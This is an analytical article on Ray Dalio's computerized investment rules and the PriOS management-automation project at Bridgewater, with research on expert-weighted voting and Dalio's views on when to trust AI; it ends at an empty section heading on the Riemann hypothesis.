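# Ray Dalio's computerized decision-making at Bridgewater and his views on AI

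## How Bridgewater turned investment judgments into computer rules

Ray Dalio is an American investor who founded Bridgewater Associates in his Manhattan apartment in 1975. Bridgewater runs hedge funds, private pools of money that can bet on prices falling as well as rising, and it became the world's largest hedge fund firm. Fortune (2009) put its assets at about $80 billion, and they later passed $160 billion. As a "macro" investor, Bridgewater trades stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities based on where it thinks whole economies are heading. Its flagship fund is Pure Alpha. In his book *Principles* (2017), part memoir and part rule book, Dalio credits his success to writing down the rules behind his decisions and programming many of them into a computer.

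Dalio stopped making the firm's investment decisions in 2020 and handed over control in 2022. Sen (2025) reported that he had since sold his remaining stake and left the board. Bridgewater's results after 2020 are therefore more evidence about his successors, who inherited his systems, than about him.

Dalio uses "principle" to mean a written rule for what to do when a certain kind of situation recurs, along with the reason for doing it. Bridgewater keeps its trading rules secret, but an invented example is to hold fewer shares when short-term interest rates rise above long-term ones, because expensive borrowing tends to slow business down. A program that applies such rules is called an expert system. People write the rules from their own understanding of cause and effect, and the computer carries them out. Back-testing a rule means running it on historical data to see how it would have done.

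### From a trader's notes to a running system

Dalio's method began as record-keeping, as he describes in passages of *Principles* that Javed reproduces in *Approaches to Data and Machine learning*. Whenever he took a position in a market, Dalio wrote down his criteria, and when he closed the trade he reviewed how well they had worked. He then realized he could write the criteria as formulas and run old data through them.

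A formula has to specify details that a sentence can leave out. To write the invented rule as a formula, somebody has to choose which two interest rates to compare, how long the gap must last, how many shares to sell and when to buy them back.

By Dalio's account, Bridgewater then back-tested its rules as far back as it could, typically more than a century, and in every country for which it had data. This breadth matters because a rule about interest rates that fits the United States since 1980 may describe little more than one long fall in rates. If the same rule fails in the 1930s or in Brazil, its author has to find the missing condition or drop the rule. Dalio wanted "timeless and universal" rules, and in a later essay, *Principled Thinking and AI Need to Go Together*, he writes that when a rule fails somewhere, he studies why and refines the criteria.

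Once a rule had passed, the computer applied it to incoming data. The first systems covered interest rates, stocks, currencies and precious metals, and Bridgewater then joined them into one system for managing all its bets together.

Once the system was running, Dalio still did his own analysis and compared it with the computer's. When the two differed, he looked for the cause. Most of the time, he writes, he had overlooked something, and he changed his mind. Sometimes he had thought of a criterion that the system lacked, and he added it. Javed compares this process with computer scientist Judea Pearl's "inference engine", which combines data with causal knowledge to answer questions. Javed finds that Pearl's diagram lacks a path from the computer's answers back to the human's knowledge.

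Before long, Dalio says, the computer was much more effective than he was, because it could weigh many things at once, quickly and without emotion. He still kept people in charge. On his website, he compares such a system to the GPS in a car, which is useful even if the driver doesn't follow every suggestion.

In *Principles*, Dalio writes that Bridgewater overrode its system less than 2 percent of the time, and that its computers took in information from over 100 million datasets and sent detailed instructions to other computers. Both figures are his own claims, and he does not define either in these passages. "Less than 2 percent of the time" could refer to trades, days or sums of money. Dalio adds that most overrides cut the firm's bets during extraordinary events that nobody had programmed the system to handle. The choice of measure therefore matters, because a few decisions in a crisis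 can affect a year's result more than hundreds of routine ones.

His example of such an event is the attack on the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Meaning Ring's *Convert your principles into algorithms and have the computer make decisions alongside* reprints another passage from the book, in which Dalio recalls feeling like hugging the computers after 9/11 and during the market fall of autumn 2008 because they never panicked. The two accounts are consistent if he made the bets smaller and let the system decide their direction, though he does not say so explicitly.

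How much a good back-test proves is debatable. In *Episode 292* of the podcast Rational Reminder, co-host and portfolio manager Benjamin Felix cites the historian Niall Ferguson's objection that Dalio's model of economic cycles cannot explain why some crises it would have predicted never happened. A similar worry applies to trading rules, because anyone who writes one today knows how the twentieth century went and can unintentionally fit the rule to it. Testing in many countries helps, but those countries went through the same world wars and Depression.

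Dalio responds that he derives his rules from logic and only then tests them against data. This is a safeguard if the logic did come first, which is hard to establish afterwards. Running the computer alongside a person on live data is a harder test because nobody yet knows the outcome, but the records of those comparisons are internal to Bridgewater.

### The thermostat example

Dalio uses a thermostat to show what a decision rule looks like in code. He starts with two principles for heating a home: turn the heat on when the temperature falls below 68 degrees, and turn it off between midnight and 5 a.m. He then combines them in one formula, which turns on the heat if the temperature is under 68 and the time is "not between 5:00 a.m. and midnight".

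The formula does the reverse of what he wants. The stretch from 5 a.m. to midnight is the whole day and evening, so the only hours outside it are the five hours of the night. To repair the formula one has to swap the two times, so that it reads "not between midnight and 5:00 a.m." With the house at 60 degrees, the two versions give these results:

| Time | What Dalio's principles require | Formula as he published it | Formula with the times swapped |
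|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. | No heat | Heat | No heat |
| 8 a.m. | Heat | No heat | Heat |

The wording is identical in the excerpt that Dalio posted on LinkedIn and that Hedge Fund Alpha republished, so it is not one copyist's typing error. Most readers probably don't notice it because they know what he means, and in ordinary speech "between five and midnight" and "between midnight and five" can pass for the same thing. But the two phrases describe different hours, and a computer would apply the order as written.

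Even the repaired formula doesn't specify when to turn the heat off, so a furnace already running at midnight would keep running. At 3 a.m. in a cold house, the two principles conflict and the formula follows the night rule, although no one said that rule should take priority. If the night were cold enough to freeze the pipes, the owner would surely want the heat on. Bridgewater kept its power to override its system for comparable events.

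Dalio's own method would catch the reversed hours at once, with one day of old temperature readings or one night with a person awake beside the thermostat. The slip is no evidence that Bridgewater's trading code contained similar ones, but errors in trading rules are harder to detect. A thermostat that works backwards makes the house cold by breakfast. In markets, luck affects results so much that a backwards rule can make money for months and a sound one can lose it, so comparing results with intentions takes far longer.

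### Rob Copeland's challenge

The journalist Rob Copeland, who covered Bridgewater for the *Wall Street Journal* and later joined the *New York Times*, disputes that the firm worked this way at all in its later years. His book *The Fund* (2023) is mostly about Bridgewater's culture and its ratings of employees, but according to a Publishers Weekly review, he also claims that Dalio's "haphazard guesses" often directed trading decisions and that Dalio's habit of expecting recessions led to losing bets.

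In the Rational Reminder interview, Copeland said that Bridgewater had about 2,000 employees at its peak, that a few hundred of them worked on investing, and that only about ten could propose a trade. The firm called this group the "circle of trust". Copeland described its work as not very quantitative. If members thought something was going to happen, he said, "they get to call that a rule". Wainewright (2023), reviewing *The Fund*, quotes Copeland's description of the circle as an unbroken ring around Dalio, whose members owed their places to loyalty as well as merit.

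The claim rests on what people told Copeland, who says he conducted hundreds of interviews for the book. Interviews are a reasonable way to learn who attended a meeting and who had the last word, but a weaker guide to what share of thousands of trades came from a formula. Copeland also calls it "risible" that rules from the 1980s could still beat markets in which everyone looks for a new edge every day. This is a fair objection to a fixed list of rules, but it has less force against a list that its owners keep revising, as Dalio says he did.

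Copeland's position is also narrower than the headlines about it suggest. He grants that Dalio studied economic history, that Bridgewater was early to rules-based investing, and that its results were outstanding until about 2005. Wainewright concludes that there was no fraud, but that a small team made the final decisions despite the talk of a machine.

Dalio's override figure and Copeland's account can both be true. A decision counts as an override only if it departs from the system. If a senior person could enter a hunch as a new rule, the resulting trade would follow the rules and would not appear among the 2 percent. So it matters whether a rule was written down with its reason and tested on the century of data before Bridgewater traded on it, or was added because Dalio believed it at the time.

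The published replies do not address this. On November 7, 2023, the day the book came out, Bridgewater called the book's overall narrative "ridiculous", cited the firm's long investment record, and said nearly 70 percent of its clients had stayed ten years or longer. In *CEO Nir Bar Dea's Statement to the Bridgewater Community* (2023), the chief executive told employees that much of the book was false but that a point-by-point answer would be a distraction.

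Dalio wrote in *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates* that Copeland had applied for a job at Bridgewater and been turned down, had relied on dismissed employees, and had made up dialogue. Daniel (2023), in *Ray Dalio slams 'tragedy' of a New York Times journalist's shocking book*, reported that Dalio told a conference in Abu Dhabi later that month that a fact-checker had found more than 400 points Copeland had invented. Daniel noted that Copeland's book disclosed his job interviews and included Bridgewater's comments throughout. Copeland stood by his work and said that neither Dalio nor the firm had raised any substantive criticism of its facts. Dalio and Bridgewater had both threatened legal action before publication, according to Institutional Investor, but neither had indicated that it would sue by the time of Daniel's report.

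In these statements, neither Dalio nor the firm described how an ordinary trade went from rule to order, which would have been the obvious way to rebut the charges about trading if they are wrong. Hedge funds normally keep their methods secret, so this omission is only weak evidence for Copeland. Client loyalty does little to support Dalio either, since clients stay for returns and reputation whether a formula or a person picks the trades.

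### What the returns can settle

Pure Alpha returned an average of 11.5 percent a year over 28 years, according to Institutional Investor (2020). Wainewright cites an estimate by the research firm LCH that Bridgewater had earned its investors $58.4 billion since it began, second only to the hedge fund firm Citadel. Such figures come from the firm, its investors or outside estimates, not from a published audit.

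The earliest returns need particular care because Bridgewater adjusted them. According to the performance disclosure in the fund listing *Bridgewater Associates, Inc. (Pure Alpha Fund II)*, returns from December 1991 to April 1999 come from a partially funded account, which held only part of the money on which Bridgewater sized its bets. The firm replaced the interest the account earned with the interest the full sum would have earned. It also subtracted its standard fees, which lowered the reported returns because those fees were higher than the ones the client actually paid.

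Bridgewater (2022) reported that the higher-risk version of Pure Alpha returned 4.4 percent a year after fees over the five years to April 2022, 4.2 percent over ten years and 8.5 percent over fifteen. At 8.5 percent a year, $100 grows to about $340 in fifteen years, while at 4.2 percent it grows to about $151 in ten. An investment in the fund must therefore have grown to about 2.25 times its value in the first five of the fifteen years, a return of between 17 and 18 percent a year. So the fund did very well from 2007 to 2012, through the financial crisis, and poorly in the decade after. Copeland is right that there was a long slump, but he dates its start too early, to around 2008 or 2009.

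Bridgewater's returns don't show whether a person or a computer rule chose the trades, because a good guess and a good rule can produce the same returns. To tell them apart, an outsider would need dated copies of the rules, the back-tests that preceded each one, and a log of trades and overrides. Even clients seem not to have asked for these records. Copeland recalls that an investor with hundreds of millions of dollars in Bridgewater's funds contacted him after reading his book to ask how the firm invested.

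The fund has since recovered under Dalio's successors. Institutional Investor (2026) reported a 34 percent gain for 2025, the largest since 2010. Kumar (2026) gave the same figure for Pure Alpha II and called 2025 that fund's best year ever. *Bridgewater's Pure Alpha up 18.4% YTD as macro strategy rebounds* (Hedgeweek, 2026) reported an 18.4 percent gain for the first nine months of 2026, citing unnamed people. The firm still describes its expert systems as the foundation of its newer work on AI.

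## Weighing opinions by track record, and the attempt to automate management

Dalio tried to manage people the way he managed money, by agreeing on criteria, writing them down and having a computer apply them. His main criterion was "believability", a rating of how much a person's opinion on a given subject deserves trust. On the Principles website, he defines believable people as those who have repeatedly and successfully done the thing in question and can logically explain the cause and effect behind their conclusions.

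Dalio wants opinions to count for more when they come from people who have a good record in a subject and can also explain it. He calls this believability weighting, and he considers it better than letting the boss decide or giving everyone an equal vote. Each requirement makes up for a weakness in the other. Someone who bought houses throughout a long boom has a fine record but may not know why prices rose, and a commentator who fluently explains every crash a week later may never have made money from one. Dalio adds that the criteria for believability must be objective and that everybody must trust them.

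### From dots to votes

Bridgewater employees used an iPad app called the Dot Collector to rate one another during meetings. Each rating, or "dot", scored a colleague on an attribute such as open-mindedness or dealing with ambiguity. The dots fed into the colleague's Baseball Card, a profile of strengths and weaknesses that anyone at the firm could look up. According to a Financial Advisor article from around 2017, there were about 3 million dots in total, or 2,000 per employee, and each card covered about 75 attributes. That is an average of about 27 dots per attribute for each person.

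Daria Rose, who interned at the firm in 2017 and 2018, spoke mostly fondly of the system in *Intern at Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Associates says she was rated* (Pringle, 2024). She thought the dots made meetings more efficient because people took care to be brief and clear. But they could also distract her, because she would catch herself wondering who had just given her a three. A friend got a negative dot for throwing a plastic bottle into the ordinary trash. A dot records how someone's conduct struck a colleague at one moment, which may have little to do with that person's judgment.

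The same app took votes and showed the equal-weighted average, the believability-weighted average and each person's vote. If the two averages agreed, the group treated the matter as settled. If not, it tried again to resolve the question, and if that failed, the believability-weighted vote prevailed.

The Responsible Party, the person accountable for the decision, could override the weighted vote for some kinds of decision, but had to try to resolve the dispute first. For others, the vote was binding. Dalio doesn't say on the website which decisions fall into which group. According to Financial Advisor, senior managers and board members were drafting a charter that would settle how to weight people's votes and which disputes should go up to the management committee.

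### How the weights decide a vote

A weighted vote is a weighted mean. Multiply each person's vote by that person's weight, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the weights:

weighted vote = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here v is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and w is the weight. In the following invented example, five people vote on a proposal, first with one set of weights and then with another:

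| Person | Vote | Weight in case 1 | Weight in case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | No | 4 | 1 |
| Carla | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| David | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Eve | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| **Equal-weighted yes** | | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Weighted yes** | | **4/13 = 31%** | **4/7 = 57%** |

Nobody changes their mind between the two cases. The proposal fails in the first and passes in the second because Ann's and Ben's opinions now carry less weight. It passes whenever their combined weight is below the 4 points on the other side, so the result depends on how the firm sets the weights.

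At Bridgewater the weights were partly circular. Financial Advisor reports that the software weighted each dot, or rating of a colleague, by the believability of the person who gave it. Ann's opinion of Ben then counts for more if people with high believability think well of her, but her own rating may depend on Ben's opinion of her. Such a calculation needs some person or fact whose standing does not come from the ratings, such as a record of past results.

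In Copeland's account in *The Fund*, a manager named Paul McDowell told Dalio that the ratings were working because they were finding talent around the firm. Dalio was annoyed and asked why believability did not cascade from him. McDowell then had a subordinate program Dalio in as the baseline in virtually all important categories, so that low marks from colleagues could not lower his rating.

In his statement rejecting the book, Dalio points out that its endnotes record denials from people whose actions it describes. Bridgewater says that the best ideas win there "regardless of position or level". About his rating, the firm told Financial Advisor that he was among its most believable people but that other believable employees could outvote him. Former employees told the magazine that everyone had to do things Dalio's way.

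As evidence that the system constrained him, Dalio says that in forty years he "never made a decision contrary to the believability-weighted decision". He says doing so would have been arrogant, though he "argued like hell" for his own view. Bridgewater didn't have iPads to vote on for most of that time, so he must be counting less formal judgments about who was believable.

How much power he gave up through this restraint depends on the weight of his vote. Suppose Ann, with her 5 points out of 13, is the founder. If all four colleagues oppose her, she loses by 8 to 5, but if only David joins her, she wins by 7 to 6. It could therefore be true both that the founder can lose a vote, as the firm might say, and that she nearly always wins, as employees might say. A founder in that position can promise never to overrule the vote and give up very little power.

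Dalio's record is a good reason to give his opinions on investing a high weight. It's harder to see why that record should protect his rating in nearly every category, as Copeland claims it did. If Copeland's account is true, the system didn't meet Dalio's own condition that the criteria be objective.

### What research on weighting experts has found

Other people have tested whether giving better judges more weight helps, and it usually does if the weights come from the right kind of record. The risk researcher Roger Cooke developed one of the main methods, the classical model. He asks experts about the quantities he wants to estimate, along with test questions from the same field whose answers they don't know but he can check later. The experts answer with ranges, such as one they are 90 percent sure contains the true value.

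Cooke then scores each expert on statistical accuracy and information. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true values fall inside the expert's ranges about as often as the expert said they would. Information measures how narrow the ranges are, because anyone can capture the true value by giving a wide enough range. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

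Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies that used this method between 2006 and 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, but this test was lenient because Colson and Cooke used the same questions that had set the performance weights.

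In a harder test, they set the weights using 80 percent of the questions and checked them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

The performance-weighted panels' advantage shrank on the held-out questions, where their combined score was about 1.4 times that of the equally weighted panels, compared with typically 3.4 times on the original questions. Their ranges were also less statistically accurate there, but the panels still scored higher because those ranges were about twice as informative. Weights based on only a few questions were unstable, and in one study, with eight experts and ten questions, equal weights did better however Colson and Cooke divided the questions.

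Cooke has a stake in the method, and some earlier tests were less favorable. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, tested the weights on it, and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objects that this test is biased, because leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who got it wrong, and the panel is then tested on that same question. The objection is sound, and the 80 percent test reduces the problem by relying less on any single question.

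In later work on the same 33 studies, Colson and Cooke reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. These people had already been chosen for their expertise, so reputation was a poor substitute for testing. This is a problem for any system that infers how good someone's judgment is from what colleagues think of them.

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that even a genuine track record can mislead. They studied a website where 1,233 volunteers estimated the probability of 104 events in politics, business and other fields, and they based their weights on the 420 people who had forecast at least ten. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100, where a person who always says "50 percent" gets 75. To avoid flattering the weights, they tested them on each event using only the data from the others:

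| How the forecasts were combined | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weighted by contribution to the crowd | 88.3 |
| Simple average of the 420 | 83.7 |
| Weighted by past score, top 220 people only | 80.1 |
| Weighted by past score, all 420 | 77.4 |

A person's contribution is the average change in the crowd's score from including that person's forecast. Weighting forecasts by contribution closed about 28 percent of the gap between the simple average and a perfect score. Weighting people by their past scores made the forecasts worse than not weighting them.

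Budescu and Chen explain this by the similarity of people's forecasts. On many questions nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly, so past scores do little to separate the experts from the rest. People score high on contribution when they are right and most of the crowd is wrong. Dalio's first test, repeated success, sounds closer to the past-score method, which did badly here, because an investor would pass it by making money when every other investor did.

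Contribution weights also beat the simple average on 71 of 90 new events. The results were weaker in economics, the field closest to Bridgewater's, where the weighted forecasts scored 78.6 and the simple average 83.7, though the 16 new economic events are too few to draw a firm conclusion. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later applied the weights to a multiyear geopolitical forecasting tournament.

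Budescu and Chen also tried the method on professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank. It raised the score of their inflation forecasts from 57.9 to 61.0. For economic growth, it raised the score only from 53.4 to 54.5, below the 57.2 that a forecaster would get by calling every outcome equally likely. Weighting can pick out the knowledgeable members of a group only if the group has some.

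The same data support one part of Dalio's design, the decision to make believability specific to a subject. Only 27 percent of the forecasters improved the crowd's forecasts of both inflation and growth, while 41 percent improved just one, even though the two are closely related. This also suggests that putting one person at the top in nearly every category would be a mistake.

This research differs most from Bridgewater's system in what goes into the weights. Cooke, Budescu and Chen all compared people's answers with what happened, while dots record what colleagues thought of one another. Dalio says the firm's tools also weigh experience and track records, but he doesn't explain on his website how much these count compared with the dots, or how the firm scores the record of, say, a personnel manager.

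Colleagues' opinions can still be useful, since someone who has watched an analyst work for ten years has probably learned something about the analyst's judgment. But if the raters share a bias, such as favoring confident speakers, collecting millions of dots will only measure that bias more precisely, not correct it.

Bridgewater's system also risked making people's votes less independent. Budescu and Chen note that crowds judge best when their members answer separately, and they cite an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which even mild social influence undermined the effect. The Dot Collector displayed everyone's votes, and the Baseball Cards showed employees whose opinion carried weight. Unless people voted before they saw the display, some would presumably have followed the most believable person in the room, whose view would then have been counted again through their votes.

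Bridgewater had the dots and the votes, and for at least some decisions it would later have known who was right. It could have tested whether people with high believability were right more often than their colleagues, and whether the weighted vote was right more often than the equal vote when the two differed. Dalio's description of the method includes no such comparison.

### PriOS and the plan to automate management

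The ratings were meant to feed a secret project to automate most of Bridgewater's management. Copeland and Bradley Hope described the project in a December 2016 *Wall Street Journal* story, which Low (2016) reprinted in *How the World's Largest Hedge Fund Wants To Assure Its Future Greatness*. Dalio had called the project "The Book of the Future" and "The One Thing" before it became the Principles Operating System, or PriOS.

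David Ferrucci ran the group behind it, the Systematized Intelligence Lab. He had led the IBM team that built Watson, the computer that beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he joined Bridgewater in 2012 or 2013, depending on the account. Slashdot's *World's Largest Hedge Fund To Replace Managers With Artificial Intelligence*, quoting the *Guardian*, dates the lab to early 2015. That January, Ferrucci also founded Elemental Cognition, in partnership with Bridgewater, to build systems that understand language and can explain their answers. The *Journal* found that he was mostly analyzing data about employees, rather than looking for hidden signals in financial markets as outsiders had expected.

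Some pieces were already in use. An app called the Contract had employees set formal goals and tracked whether they met them. The Coach directed people with a question to the relevant passage of Dalio's principles, the Combinator matched people to jobs using their dots, and the Dispute Resolver guided two people through a disagreement. The system drew on the dots, personality tests, and a written exam that scored managers' conceptual skill. This score was called a "stratum", and Dalio's was the highest at the firm. The software also rated him the most believable employee in matters such as investing and leadership.

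In planned later versions, two employees who disagreed would type in their opinions, and PriOS would rank them, consult the principles and recommend what to do. Eventually it was meant to predict how meetings would end and tell people what to do during the day, including whether to make a particular phone call. Morris (2016), in *The World's Biggest Hedge Fund is Embedding Its Founder's Brain*, summarized the *Journal* story as saying that the system would also guide hiring, firing and promotion, and that a major motive was to preserve Dalio's approach after he left.

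According to the *Journal*, Dalio wanted PriOS to determine nearly three-quarters of management decisions within five years. Many of the remaining employees would design its criteria and step in when something went wrong. The story doesn't define "management decision", and the target is much less ambitious if phone calls count the same as dismissals. Business Insider's *The world's largest hedge fund is building an AI engine* repeated the figure and added that the system would handle day-to-day investment management, a claim that isn't in the *Journal* story.

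Dalio replied in January 2017 in a LinkedIn post, which MacroVoices republished as *The Fake and Distorted News Epidemic and Bridgewater's Recent Experience*. He called the description of the project "sensationalistic and misleading". One employee had told the *Journal* that the work was "like trying to make Ray's brain into a computer", and Dalio answered that people at Bridgewater were writing the criteria together. He did not dispute the target of three-quarters or the five-year schedule. The *Journal* told *Institutional Investor* that it stood by its reporting.

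In the same post, Dalio said that Bridgewater was doing for management what it had done for investing for thirty years. In a TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that the firm ran algorithms alongside people's thinking in both areas. Bridgewater wrote its management rules in a similar way to its investing rules, but it could not test them as well. Markets produce prices every day, and the firm could try a trading rule on a century of them. A firm that hires one candidate over another never finds out how the other would have done, and it doesn't have a century of comparable hiring decisions to consult.

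Copeland's *The Fund* suggests that testing was indeed the weak point. He writes that nobody had validated the ratings before the firm built on them and that many of the attributes overlapped. If "humble" and "open-minded" measure much the same thing, one impression of a person counts twice. He also says that Dalio asked for particular people's ratings to be changed. If so, PriOS would have learned some of Dalio's opinions as if they were everyone's, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the criteria were collective.

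According to Copeland, the project cost more than $100 million, and layoffs came in late 2021, just as the five years ran out. Dalio and Bridgewater rejected the book in statements that do not mention PriOS, its cost or requests to change ratings. Much of the reporting on the project from 2016 onward also comes from Copeland, so the newspaper story and the book are not independent evidence.

Fortune (2023) reported that Bridgewater had begun overhauling its culture before Dalio gave up control in 2022, and that the new management was putting more money and talent into AI and machine learning. When Pringle wrote about the dots in 2024, she could not confirm whether the firm still used them.

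## What Dalio said from 2017 to 2019 about when to trust a computer

While Bridgewater was building PriOS, Dalio published two principles about computers in *Principles*. In 5.11, *Convert your principles into algorithms*, he encourages readers to have a computer make decisions alongside them. In 5.12, *Be Cautious about Trusting AI without Having Deep Understanding*, he warns them not to act on rules that a computer has found by itself and they cannot explain. The two are consistent because the computer in 5.11 follows rules that people wrote. Dalio repeated the warning in interviews and talks until 2019, when he was still one of Bridgewater's chief investment officers.

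### What computers and people each do better

In Dalio's view, computers are faster and more reliable than people and can take in far more information. They work around the clock, suggest possibilities nobody had thought of, and never panic or follow the crowd. He thinks people are better at imagination, creativity and combining separate ideas into a whole. He wrote that it would be "decades—and maybe never" before computers could match many of these abilities, so he expected people and computers to work together rather than compete.

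His main reason is that evolution has shaped the brain for millions of years and much of our thinking is subconscious. We can't fully model what we don't understand, he argues, any more than an animal without abstract thought could define and replicate it. This argument holds for expert systems, because somebody has to write each rule, but not for machine learning, in which a program can acquire an ability from examples without anyone being able to describe how. Dalio knows this, since he warns against rules that nobody can describe in 5.12.

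He also writes that software developers and mathematicians "aren't running away with all the rewards", and concludes from this that common sense, imagination and determination matter more. But Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg both started as programmers, and differences in people's incomes show little about what computers will be able to do.

Dalio's point about values is stronger. A computer can estimate how working late will affect someone's career, but it can't tell that person how much a missed evening with the children matters. But he also expects computer assistants to learn what their users value. These claims are compatible if a program can learn people's values but can't choose them for people.

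Lex Fridman, an AI researcher, questioned Dalio about this division of labor in a 2019 interview, part of which appears in AI Podcast Clips' *Ray Dalio: Artificial Intelligence Principles*. Dalio had said it would be a long time before AI had the judgment to raise a child, but also that he had managed to express almost everything in algorithms, including things he had thought impossible to express that way. Fridman asked whether society could then write down principles for raising children and automate them. Dalio agreed that a computer could apply such principles once people had thought of them, but said the originality "will not come from machine learning".

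So Dalio distinguishes between inventing criteria and applying them, no matter how hard the decision is. He made the same distinction that year in a talk at the Bridge Forum, according to a summary by GIC, the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund that helped create the event.

### Three kinds of computerized decision-making

Dalio divides computerized decision-making into three classes, which he says are his own and not the ones in common use among technologists:

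| Class | Where the decision rule comes from | Where Dalio considers it suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Expert system | People write it from their understanding of cause and effect | Investing at Bridgewater |
| Mimicking | A computer copies patterns it has observed, without the logic behind them | Games with fixed rules, and other things that happen reliably over and over |
| Data mining | A powerful computer searches huge amounts of data for patterns | Decisions where future events will have the same range as past ones |

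Mimicking and data mining are hard to tell apart, because in both the computer takes its rule from data and nobody supplies a reason for the rule. Dalio attributes nearly the same strengths and weaknesses to both. In his conversation with Fridman, he reduced the classes to two. You either express your own thinking as an algorithm or put in data and ask the computer for the algorithm, which he called machine learning. He said the equations machine learning produces are often impossible to understand.

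### Why he distrusts unexplained rules in markets

A computer that learns from past data can go wrong when the future is different. Dalio's example is the 2008 financial crisis. In the passage that Hedge Fund Alpha republished, he writes that nearly everyone else assumed the future would be similar to the past, while Bridgewater looked at cause and effect and saw what was going on. Pure Alpha did well through the crisis, which fits his account. But Bridgewater also overrode its rules in extraordinary events, so some of the benefit probably came from people who understood what was happening and could step in.

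A second danger is that a rule can stop working because people have discovered it. Suppose a share has risen from $100 to $103 every January. Once enough investors know this, they buy in December and push the price up to $103 before January begins, which leaves nothing to gain. If they push it too high, to $105, the price will probably fall in January and it would be better to sell, but a program based only on the old data will keep buying.

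Rules with sound logic behind them also stop making money once everybody uses them. But someone who knows why a rule worked can check whether the reason still holds, rather than having to wait for losses.

Dalio also worries that computers confuse correlation with cause. People wake up and then eat breakfast, so a computer might conclude that waking up makes them hungry. This mistake does no harm on ordinary mornings, because the prediction is still right, but the prediction fails when the phone wakes someone at 1 a.m. after a large dinner.

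For these reasons, Dalio would rather make a few bets in which he is highly confident than many in which he is less so. The mathematics alone doesn't favor either choice. Suppose an investor makes n independent bets of equal size, each with expected gain g and standard deviation s, which measures how widely the results vary. For all the bets together, the ratio of expected gain to risk is:

√n × g/s

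Four bets with a ratio of 0.5 each therefore give a combined ratio of 1, and so do 100 bets with a ratio of 0.1 each. But a computer that searches through thousands of patterns will find many that arose by chance and have a true ratio of zero. Bets that seemed independent can also all fail in the same crisis. Asking for a reason behind each bet helps with both problems, though people are good at inventing reasons for chance patterns.

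### The rule and his doubts about it

Dalio gave Fridman his rule as a condition with two parts: don't rely on AI when you lack deep understanding and the future may not resemble the past. By deep understanding he means knowing the cause-and-effect relationships that lead you to place the bet. The warning applies in only one of the four possible cases:

| | You have deep understanding | You lack deep understanding |
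|---|---|---|
| **The future will resemble the past** | No objection | No objection |
| **The future can differ from the past** | No objection | Do not rely on AI |

In an October 2017 interview quoted in Melin's *Ray Dalio: AI "Could Lead To Our Demise"*, Dalio said more bluntly that people in the fourth case "will blow up", which is traders' slang for losing so much money that you go out of business.

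Dalio's example of a safe case is surgery. He told Fridman that he would be comfortable with robots trained to operate using video of many surgeons, even if nobody understood their algorithms, because surgeons handle appendicitis the same way again and again. Most operations may be like that, but a patient with unusual anatomy could differ from every case in the videos. Somebody therefore has to understand surgery, though not necessarily the algorithm, to judge whether future operations will resemble past ones.

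The GIC summary adds the qualification that events often surprise experienced investors because they last happened before those investors were born. In such cases the future differs only from the part of the past that people looked at, so a longer record would help even without deeper understanding.

Dalio has serious doubts about his own rule. He says mimicking and data-mining systems could be "extremely useful" where conditions stay the same. He imagines a computer that finds a formula for how species change over time. Ideally, people would simplify the formula until they understood it, but that might take forever because of the brain's limits. If the formula accounted for the evolution of all species through all time, he writes, the risk of relying on it for the next fifty years might be low compared with the benefits, which could include helping to cure genetic diseases.

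This example suggests that the need for understanding depends on how long the record is compared with how far ahead one wants to predict. Fifty years is a tiny addition to the billions of years that life has existed, but it is half the length of a century of market data. So Dalio could accept the unexplained formula for evolution and still reject an unexplained trading rule.

He goes further and writes that "we may be too hung up on understanding", since conscious thinking is only one part of understanding. He finds understanding exciting, educational and less risky, but he isn't sure whether habit or logic draws him to it. He says he wants to discuss this with the best minds in AI.

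He was more certain that competition would push other people into bigger and bigger bets on relationships that computers find but nobody understands. He expected some of these bets to pay off and others to backfire. He thought AI would bring "incredibly fast and remarkable advances" but feared that it "could lead to our demise".

Dalio doesn't explain how failed bets would lead to humanity's demise rather than just bankruptcies. The danger he describes comes from people relying on computers, and he doesn't discuss computers pursuing their own goals. His rule offers little protection against this danger, because an investor who follows the rule may lose clients to rivals who ignore it, at least until the rivals' bets fail.

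### What Deep Blue actually did

Dalio's example of successful mimicking is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He writes that programmers can create valuable chess programs by analyzing great players' moves, and that Deep Blue won "using just this approach".

Dalio's description is mostly wrong. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built Deep Blue, list the main factors in its success as a special chess chip, many processors working in parallel, extended searches, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. Only the database fits his description.

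To choose a move, a program like Deep Blue works through its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scores the positions it reaches with the evaluation function, for example by counting pieces and assessing the king's safety. It then picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies well. Search extensions let it look further ahead in lines of play that seem critical.

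People wrote the criteria and the computer did the processing, so in Dalio's own terms Deep Blue is closer to an expert system than to mimicking, and a better example for principle 5.11 than for 5.12. The mistake also matters for his rule, because fixed rules can make a computer reliable even when the situation is new. Deep Blue could play well in positions that no grandmaster had faced because the rules of chess still applied in them.

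### The Riemann hypothesis and Dalio's prediction

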